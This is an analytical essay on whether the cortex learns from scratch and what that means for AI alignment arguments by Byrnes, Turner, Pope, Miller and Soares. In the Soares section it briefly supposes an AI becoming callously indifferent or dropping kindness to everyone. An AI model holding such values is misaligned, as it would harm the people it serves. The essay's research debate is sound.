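The hypothesis could fail in ways that matter very differently to these arguments. The table starts with the mildest failure.

| What the brain turns out to have | Designers must steer unlabelled concepts by reward | Simple rewards yield rich, stable values | Engineers could soon copy the algorithm | Evolution is a poor analogy for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured wiring without concepts | Survives | Survives | Survives, with more to copy | Survives |
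| Prewired sensory features | Survives | Survives | Slightly weaker | Survives |
| Innate valuing circuits in the amygdala or striatum | Weaker, because reward is not the only inherited source of motives | Falls if it depends on crude reward, otherwise weaker | Survives for ability but not for human-like motives | Weaker |
| Innate concepts at fixed places in the cortex | Survives for an AI that starts at random, but people are no longer an example of it | Falls | Weaker | Mostly falls, except the point about lost learning |

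Structured wiring is already close to established, since young neurons connect preferentially to particular cell types and sometimes to their sister neurons. This wiring gives engineers more detail to reproduce. Byrnes mentions a map that divides the cortex into 180 areas, but says future researchers could take such details from the published literature and might not need them all, because some may only speed up learning. His evidence is that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, but Makin and Krakauer's criticism of cortical reorganisation weakens this evidence.

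Wiring could still affect values. Pope notes that a brain's layout, and even the amount of random noise in its neurons, influences which patterns it learns most easily. Two learners with identical rewards could therefore come to want somewhat different things. Copying the human reward function into a very different architecture risks producing different values, whether or not the cortex learns from scratch.

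Prewired sensory features would refute a strict reading of the hypothesis, but they would not give genes access to abstract concepts. Turner notes that human values can be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex does not learn from scratch. He treats learning from scratch as a sufficient condition for that inaccessibility, so if the hypothesis is wrong, he loses his simplest reason for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true.

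Prewired features matter more to the timetable for copying the brain. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Jan first called learning from scratch computationally intractable. Byrnes replied that he had trained a randomly initialized image network on his laptop. Jan then made a weaker claim, that a child has so much to learn in so little time that any head start might be necessary. But Jan did not think a program strictly needed what evolution put in the cortex, since it might just take longer to reach a similar state without it. That matters because engineers can give a machine far more data than a child gets. The transformers that recognised objects about as well as newly hatched chicks started with no knowledge of objects.

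### If some values are already there

Innate valuing circuits would weaken the arguments about AI values more. The cortical amygdala is the best current candidate, because mice need it to avoid fox odour and to be attracted to the smell of roses. Those are reactions to sensory cues, but a similar circuit elsewhere could in principle favour some kinds of thought before it had been trained by any reward.

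If the cortex does not learn from scratch, one of Byrnes's arguments for tracing all motives to the hypothalamus and brainstem would fail. He says that MuZero, a program that learns to play games through reinforcement, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This holds for a network that starts with random weights, but one that started with useful weights would already act in a particular way, and a constant reward of zero would not train it to stop. The comparison therefore assumes that the cortex learns from scratch.

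How much this matters depends on whether the circuits keep learning. In the earlier model of twins learning to enjoy company, the starting value's influence soon vanished. Byrnes similarly argues that AI designers should mostly forget about a system's "childhood environment", because a system that keeps learning will settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world.

An inherited preference could fade in the same way, unless it stopped the learner from trying the alternatives. Someone born with a strong aversion to a food might never taste it, and so never learn that they liked it. A circuit that did not learn would keep its influence for life, and Byrnes could reasonably move it into the Steering Subsystem, as he considered doing with the medial amygdala. Designers who wanted to reproduce human motives would then have more circuits to copy, but they could treat these much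 like extra reward rules.

If the cortex has innate preferences, that would hardly affect the prospect of copying human ability, since a machine doesn't need inherited fears to do physics. But it would be easier to build a capable system without human-like motives, because a team could reproduce the general learning algorithm and leave out inherited preferences that nobody had noticed. Byrnes already worries that progress on the algorithm will outpace progress on motives, and he wishes researchers would stop working on the algorithm until safety has advanced much further.

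Shard theory would be weakened most if it allowed only crude rewards, because values that seemed to be learned from sugar, warmth and smiles might get part of their content from inherited circuits. A version with intricate rewards could include a few such circuits, but human values would no longer be evidence that a few simple rewards are enough to produce them.

### If concepts have fixed places

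If every cortex instead came with a working concept of another person, always in the same region, genes could attach feelings to that region directly. Blind and sighted people might then share values because they inherited them, whatever their experience, so Pope's evidence about blindness would be weak. Their shared values would be evidence that genes produce values reliably, but very little evidence about how reliably learning does.

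If the hypothesis is wrong, designers of an AI with random starting weights would still face the problem of unlabelled concepts. They might even benefit, since Turner argued in 2022 that it would be enormously important for AI safety if evolution had solved this problem in a way developers could copy. Gradient routing, the training method that led him to raise his estimate in 2024, already does something similar in artificial networks.

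However, a learned concept can also have a predictable place in the cortex, as the reading area shows. Genes could connect such a region to reward even if everything in it came from experience. Learning from scratch would then be true, but Turner's conclusion would fail for any concept that reliably had a region of its own. Either claim can be true while the other is false, so an experiment that settles one may leave the other open.

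Pope suggests another way genes could shape values: they could build circuits sensitive to the patterns of brain activity typical of anger or awe. This does not require concepts to be innate or to sit in fixed places in the brain. As evidence that such patterns exist, scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity can be used to identify a person's emotions better than chance. Pope thinks differences in how rewarding awe feels might make some people more religious than others. This is speculation, and a signal that beats chance may still be too crude to train anything. But if he is right, genes could influence a value as abstract as religious devotion without encoding anything about religion.

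### Evolution as pretraining

On the evolutionary pretraining view, natural selection gives the brain a first round of training, and experience continues that training over a lifetime. Midler and Vazquez call natural selection an additional form of optimisation on a brain's initial state.

If that first round put values into the cortex, a brain-like AGI with a perfect copy of the human reward function could still turn out very differently from a person, because its designers would have skipped that round. The evolution analogy would also regain some force. Selection would have shaped the learning parts of the brain directly and left them with preferences that had been correlated with having descendants, such as an interest in sex, rather than a wish for descendants.

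Evolution would still be only a loose comparison for AI training. Training adjusts every weight in a direction that reduces the error, while natural selection can only favour some whole organisms over others and has to pass its results through a small genome. Developers can also reward a system directly for the behaviour they want, whereas no innate circuit rewards people for the thought of having descendants. Pope adds that to repeat the human case exactly, a developer would have to build a learner whose own goals made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than went into building it, and then leave it unsupervised.

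Selection could also have prepared the cortex to learn faster without giving it values, as in Midler and Vazquez's simulation. This would make the brain harder to copy than Byrnes expects, since some of its efficiency would come from starting weights that nobody can read off the genome. It would affect the arguments about values much less.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* defends evolution's record on different grounds, arguing that human intelligence succeeded by evolution's own measure because it enormously increased the number of people. The essay also argues that if clever species often stopped pursuing what evolution had selected them for, we should find traces of some that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and we don't. But we know of only one species that has built a civilisation, so we can't tell how often this goes wrong. The argument is about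 outcomes, so its strength doesn't depend on what the cortex contains at birth.

### Should alignment research study evolved adaptations?

Miller argues in *Biomimetic alignment* that AI researchers should learn from the way evolution aligned brains with genes. He describes a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature had one network that chose actions and another that judged how well things were going. Genes set the action network's starting weights, which then changed through learning, and fixed the judging network's weights for life. The environment provided no rewards. Creatures with bad judging networks got better at harmful things, such as running towards predators, until selection removed them.

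Miller argues that evolution found good reward circuits only through a huge number of failures, and that AI developers can't risk that many. He adds that evolution built many specialised motives instead of one master goal. An animal needs inherited mating preferences, for example, because it can't learn whom to mate with from the number of its grandchildren. That result comes far too late, and many invertebrates die before they see any offspring. Miller would divide AI alignment in a similar way, with separate solutions for preventing cyberattacks, sharing resources with people, and looking after children.

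Byrnes replied that the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error. He agreed that human reward circuitry is complicated, but thought that specialised motives must still feed into one overall judgement. He also accepts that there are evolved detectors for things like spiders, snakes and faces, but thinks they are in the brainstem.

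Miller presents his view as a rejection of shard theory, but his advice to study adaptations doesn't depend on the hypothesis being false. If the cortex learns from scratch, the adaptations to study are the innate rewards. Byrnes recommends research on these rewards, both to work out how human social instincts operate and to develop better reward functions for machines. The Asterisk essay argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected the signals that should drive learning. If the hypothesis is false, researchers would also have to look for adaptations in the amygdala, the striatum or the cortex. Simulations like Ackley and Littman's can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because their designers choose what the genes may specify.

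### Is kindness an accident of human evolution?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the hope that AI systems will become kind if they grow up among others who reward kindness. He attributes versions of this hope to several people, including shard theorists.

He points out that kindness was only one way to gain allies and raise more children. A creature could also have built a reputation for honesty, made its intentions easy for others to read, or merged completely with its allies. The details of human kindness could have differed too, including how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating people notice, and how far they adopt someone else's goals. If enough of these details were different, we might not recognise the result as kindness.

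Empathy may also depend on the design of the human mind. Soares thinks people plausibly use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain can easily cause pain. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to an emotion, or might represent people in a completely different format from itself. It could then receive the same training as a child and learn something other than empathy.

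His last objection is that small differences in how a mind reflects on and settles its own conflicts could lead to large differences in what it ends up valuing. A person who enjoys mocking opponents may have a slight doubt about it, think it over and eventually stop. An AI might notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by no longer being kind to anyone.

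Soares's case doesn't require innate content in the cortex. Byrnes accepts learning from scratch and still expects a brain-like AGI with the wrong reward function to be callously indifferent to people. His proposed mechanism for empathy relies on much the same overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. He is more hopeful than Soares that researchers could identify the ingredients and build them in, though he says nobody yet knows what reward function would work.

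Pope and Soares disagree mainly about how much the details matter. Pope's strongest evidence is that people with very different experience, such as blind and sighted people, end up with similar values. Soares can answer that these people still share a human architecture and human rewards, which an AI might lack. Innate valuing circuits or innate concepts would strengthen that answer, because kindness would then depend on even more of what people inherit. Proof that the cortex learns from scratch would not refute Soares's answer, since the details he means could all lie in the reward function and the wiring.
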